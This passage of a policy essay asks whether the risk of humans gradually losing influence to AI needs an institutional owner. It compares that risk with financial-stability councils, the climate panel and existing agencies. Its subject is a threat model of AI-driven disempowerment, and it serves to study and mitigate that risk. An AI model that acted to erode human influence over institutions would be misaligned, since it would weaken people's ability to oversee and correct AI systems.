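Even AI that represented each person faithfully might not be enough. Duvenaud imagines monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have honest human advocates, who see what is coming but can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and so become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them. Duvenaud offers this as an analogy and invites people to say where it fails.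 He also admits that AI systems loyal to one person or organization will eventually start working on the problem themselves. Leaving everything to them would mean betting on their bargaining ability before knowing how good it is.

Kulveit's account of the motives behind this is less convincing. He thinks it isn't in an AI company's interest for its researchers to engage deeply with the argument, and points to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay is detailed about progress in biology but mostly just calls for a conversation about what happens once the present economy stops making sense. Similarly, Duvenaud spent two years asking people at the major labs, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like, and reports that most had clearly not thought about it much. Both accounts date from around the time of the paper, and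 Anthropic has since worked with Douglas and Duvenaud on disempowerment in conversations, so the companies aren't avoiding the subject altogether.

Explaining disagreement by people's motives is also risky, because every objection can then be treated as further evidence. Kulveit himself ends by saying that he doesn't really know what is going on. Some of the people he met may have thought the argument weak. Others had a practical reason to work on something else. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, who works on technical alignment, admitted to an impulse to dismiss the problem, having plenty of ideas about alignment and none about gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud likewise calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". An owner of the research agenda could help by producing well-defined projects that newcomers can start right away.

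### Urgent work and slow risks

A body that accepted the job might still lose its staff to more urgent work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions favour visible crises over invisible structural risks, and that AI will make this much worse. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make short, emotional problems look more urgent than slow ones, and institutions move money and experts to the visible problems. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more of it to AI, and the people who could have questioned the AI lose their skills or leave.

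A ministry with twenty analysts who study slow trends could end up with none doing that work, even if nobody cut their budget or decided to close the unit. If the ministry reassigns ten of them for a year in each crisis, and two of the ten never return and aren't replaced, only ten will be left after five crises. The ministry will then reassign all ten in the sixth.

In the last stage of Sahoo's argument, governments write the values of one moment into the AI systems that allocate resources. People's values keep changing, but by then no institution can revise the systems. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for contesting an AI's decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

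Those numbers come from a model, not from data on any real government, so they are best read as an illustration of the argument. Sahoo also calls short-sightedness the main way disempowerment happens, but doesn't compare it with the loss of tax revenue or bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues emphasize. Even a far-sighted ministry could stop needing its citizens. The weaker claim, that slow risks get less attention than visible ones, is much easier to believe.

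Sahoo proposes giving institutions devoted to prevention constitutionally protected budgets, which only a supermajority could change and which could not be diverted during a crisis. A diffuse risk would then have an owner with its own money, though Sahoo accepts that some of the money would be wasted. Central banks and courts show that legislatures can sometimes limit their own power in this way. But the legislature would have to act while the problem was still invisible, when Sahoo expects it to be attending to other problems.

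Sahoo also proposes separate forums in different regions, sectors and generations where people keep debating what they value, which an owner can't do for them. In October 2026, Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots at work, made the same point to CBS News, saying that many people feel powerless because the problem needs "a whole-of-society approach". Landymore (2026) repeated the remark the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

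Chooi's remark describes how much effort is needed, and it's compatible with the risk having an owner. A vaccination campaign also needs the whole of society, because millions of people must turn up, but a health ministry still orders the doses and tracks who has had them. Without anyone in that role, a "whole-of-society" effort can easily leave everyone waiting for everyone else.

### Financial risk and its overseers

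Systemic financial risk is the danger that trouble in one place spreads through the whole financial system. It too grows out of many separate decisions. A thousand banks can each make mortgage loans that look sensible and together inflate a housing market. After the crash of 2008, the United States and the European Union each set up a body to watch for it.

The American body is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury secretary and includes the heads of the federal financial regulators. The U.S. Treasury describes its mission as dealing with threats "before they can translate into real economic harms". The council can collect information from regulators, ask a research office for data, point out gaps in regulation and recommend changes (Federal Register, 2026). Its strongest power is to *designate* a financial company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer,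 for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Designation requires the support of two thirds of the voting members, including the chair.

The council can measure risk far better than anyone studying disempowerment can. A bank that has lent 100 and borrowed 92 of it has 8 of its own money to absorb losses. A 5 percent fall in the value of its loans leaves it with 3, and an 8 percent fall leaves it with nothing. Regulators can collect this capital figure from every bank, see which banks are closest to failing, and estimate how a fall in house prices would affect them. Treasury staff brief the council on financial conditions every quarter, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), and in September 2026 they judged the financial system resilient.

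Even so, the council can't see everything. Volkova (2026), in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*, reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, saw no additional danger for now from private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks), but said that the market is opaque and that more information is needed. Good information doesn't guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days in March 2023, although the Federal Reserve, which has a seat on the council, supervised it.

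The council has hardly used its strongest power. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and all four have since lost the designation. A court overturned the insurer MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the council hadn't considered what designation would cost the company. The council hasn't designated a firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

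*Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (CIGFO, 2026), by the inspectors general who oversee financial regulators, found that the council's designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said it had no company to consider. Two other committees were meeting regularly to look for threats, and the auditors found no fault with the council's efforts. They recommended changing the charter so that the designations committee meets only when it has a case. They did not judge whether the designation process worked, because the council was about to change it.

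After more than fifteen years, it is hard to say whether the council has succeeded. The absence of designations could mean that no company was dangerous enough, that the possibility of designation kept companies careful, or that the council was reluctant to act after losing in court. The second premise of the case against an owner, that no agreed measure shows success, is therefore partly true of the council, even though it has good measures of danger and the best financial data in the world.

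The council has also changed its definition of a threat, replacing its guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and proposing another version in March 2026. Under the 2023 version, a threat was something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal in the Federal Register would require severe damage to the broader economy. A fund whose collapse made loans scarce for small firms for six months, after which the economy recovered, might count as a threat under the 2023 wording but not under the proposed one. Before designating a company, the council would also have to weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains these changes with reference to past litigation.

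The proposal would also have the council consider whether financial regulation threatens stability by holding back growth. That may be sensible policy, but it shows how far new leaders can redirect a risk's owner when its goal is open to interpretation. A future office for protecting human influence could start by questioning automation in government. After an election, new leaders could tell it that the real threat to people's influence is the rules that keep them from using AI.

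The European Systemic Risk Board, chaired by the president of the European Central Bank, has less power. It regularly publishes risk indicators and can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. In 2016 the board warned eight countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it sent formal recommendations to six of them, which suggests that the warnings hadn't been enough. Still, having to explain inaction in writing puts some pressure on a finance minister.

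Gradual disempowerment would be harder for an owner to manage than financial risk. Regulators can measure a bank's capital and know what level is dangerous, but nobody knows how much influence people can lose before they can't win it back. Visible financial crises also happen every decade or so, which lets regulators test their indicators and reminds politicians why they fund this work. People could lose their influence without any such event. Financial regulators are also mostly separate from the firms they watch. An office that monitored human influence would be part of a state that might itself be losing its reasons to listen to people, and if AI companies paid most of the taxes, they would be funding the office too.

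### What the climate panel does

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, comes closer to what an early owner might look like, because it has no authority. It runs no laboratories or weather stations. Volunteer scientists write its reports, in which they assess published research and say how much confidence each finding warrants. Governments then approve the summaries line by line.

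The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Since 1990, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen from about 23 billion tonnes to more than 37 billion. Hardly anyone counts this as a failure of the panel, because cutting emissions was never its job. A narrow mandate can evidently protect a risk's owner from blame for things it can't control. But the rise in emissions also shows that assessing a risk does little to make coordination easier, since governments have known about climate change for more than thirty years.

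The panel's origin is partly a counterexample to Sahoo, because it shows that a slow problem can get an institution without a disaster if someone can measure its progress. Governments created the panel before most voters had noticed any harm from climate change, in large part because scientists had been recording carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. The air contained about 315 parts per million then and contains more than 420 today. Physics explains why more of the gas warms the planet, and anyone with the right equipment can check the reading.

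The comparison fails most badly because nobody can draw such a curve for human influence. The indicators proposed so far cover committees, conversations or tax revenue, and there is no accepted theory of how to combine them or how a change in one leads to a loss of influence. There is also very little research to assess, so a panel set up now would spend its first report describing gaps. The volume on physical science in the existing panel's latest round of reports drew on more than 14,000 studies. Kulveit estimates in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that probably fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously in early 2025.

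Copying the panel's procedures would cause further problems. The panel takes six years or more to complete a full round of reports. If a body on that schedule had reported on AI in 2020, its report would have predated ChatGPT, and it would only now be finishing the next one. Line-by-line approval would also be awkward, because governments would be editing conclusions about whether they still depend on their citizens.

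The International AI Safety Report already does similar work to the climate panel's, but faster. Led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it assesses research on AI for governments. Douglas, Duvenaud, Davidson, Kasirzadeh and Kapoor all helped write its 2026 edition. Two of them co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", and the others dispute that paper's argument or describe the danger differently. A small first step would be for them to try to agree on a page listing what is known about loss of human influence, what isn't, and which data would settle it.

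| Kind of ownership | Financial risk in the United States | Climate change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Central banks, a Treasury research office, universities | Science funders, guided by gaps the panel points out | A few researchers, voluntarily |
| Indicators | The oversight council, every quarter | Weather services and space agencies | Nobody regularly |
| Budget | $9.3 million for the council, far more for its members | Governments and international funds | General grants to a few groups |
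| Authority to act | Regulators, and the council through designation | Governments | Parliaments and regulators, each over one part |

Neither of the older risks, financial risk and climate change, has a single owner. One body is responsible for looking at financial risk as a whole, but it works alongside agencies with thousands of staff. Climate change has a body that assesses the risk, while others take the measurements and make the decisions.

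### When people think somebody else has it covered

Naming an owner could make everyone else less careful. Suppose a country's ministries buy 2,000 AI systems a year, and a lawyer in each ministry asks whether citizens will still be able to appeal to a person. The government then opens an office for human influence, and the lawyers refer the question there instead. The office has enough staff to examine 50 purchases a year, so the other 1,950 get less scrutiny than before, even though each has a form on file showing that the office was informed.

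Duvenaud had a similar worry about the workshops. After the first one, he wrote that he had hoped it would make more people realize there was still basically no plan, but feared it would instead suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation. He didn't think a conference about having no plan would be productive or get much attention, and he asked readers how to avoid both problems. A polished programme, a university's name and well-known speakers make an event look competent, whatever the speakers say.

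The law that created the American council addresses a version of this problem. According to the Federal Register, one of the council's purposes is to end the expectation that the government will shield large financial companies' shareholders and creditors from losses. Investors who expect a rescue take bigger risks, so having a protector can add to the danger.

There is little evidence that giving a risk an owner makes others complacent. The council's designations committee existed on paper and never met, but it is not a clear example because CIGFO found that other committees were doing the monitoring. It is also unclear how much an owner of gradual disempowerment could reduce other people's efforts, since few people may feel responsible for it now.

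An owner can reduce the danger by publishing what it doesn't know as prominently as what it does. Cook's remarks on private credit were a fair attempt, since they combined a mild judgement with an admission that the data are poor, but the headline of Volkova's article included only the judgement. A body that monitored human influence should expect headlines to leave out such caveats too, so it should state in its first line what data are missing.

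### Dividing the work among existing bodies

The alternative is to give the work to institutions that already have data, lawyers and legal powers. A tax authority knows what share of revenue comes from wages. A labour inspectorate can find out what still stops during a strike, and an electoral commission can see who pays for campaigns. Competition regulators can break up companies, which no new office could do for years. The financial council discussed AI's effects on finance at its July 2026 meeting without a new mandate. Ten agencies are also harder to capture or abolish than one. People who know how a ministry works are more likely to notice when its officials have stopped disagreeing with the software.

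On these grounds, existing bodies have the better claim to authority. They can act on the part of the problem they understand, and they answer to courts and voters. The difficulty is Kulveit's shell game. The tax authority might report that taxes on wages have fallen from 50 to 35 percent of revenue, but that total revenue is healthy. The inspectorate might report that strikes have become shorter and less disruptive, and the electoral commission might report that donations from AI companies have doubled, all of them legal. No agency would have found anything wrong in its own field, but someone who read all three reports would see that the state depends less on its workers while the companies replacing them have more political influence.

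Even a good division of labour needs a reader, and the financial bodies suggest what powers that reader should have. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the American council could notify a regulator in writing of a potential risk and request a written answer, within a set period, on what the regulator plans to do. Europe's board already asks governments to act or explain why they haven't. A body with this right could ask the finance ministry how citizens would defend their payments if wages stopped funding the state, and publish the answer. Because it would be asking a question and not imposing a ban, it would not need to prove in court how much influence people had lost.

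An existing institution, such as a national audit office, could own part of this risk. It already audits every ministry, reports to parliament and has some protection from the sitting government. It could add a yearly chapter on where people can still overrule, refuse or replace the AI systems that the state relies on. Few auditors know much about culture or companionship, so that part of the risk would stay with researchers.

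The financial council approved $9.3 million for 2027, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*. This is a modest sum, about six times the grant recommended for the Prague group in 2026. It is enough for the council because its members do the supervising and supply much of the information. A body that reads reports on human influence would have no such members at first, and would have to persuade agencies to collect figures that none of them now collects for this purpose.

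Written questions may also prove too weak. If agencies kept answering them but changed nothing while several indicators worsened, the case for giving someone authority would become stronger, and there would be a record to show a court. If the indicators stayed flat for ten years as AI spread, parliament could drop the chapter. The office would need to write down before it started which figures would count as worse, because the financial council has already shown how easily a government can move a threshold when it wants to.
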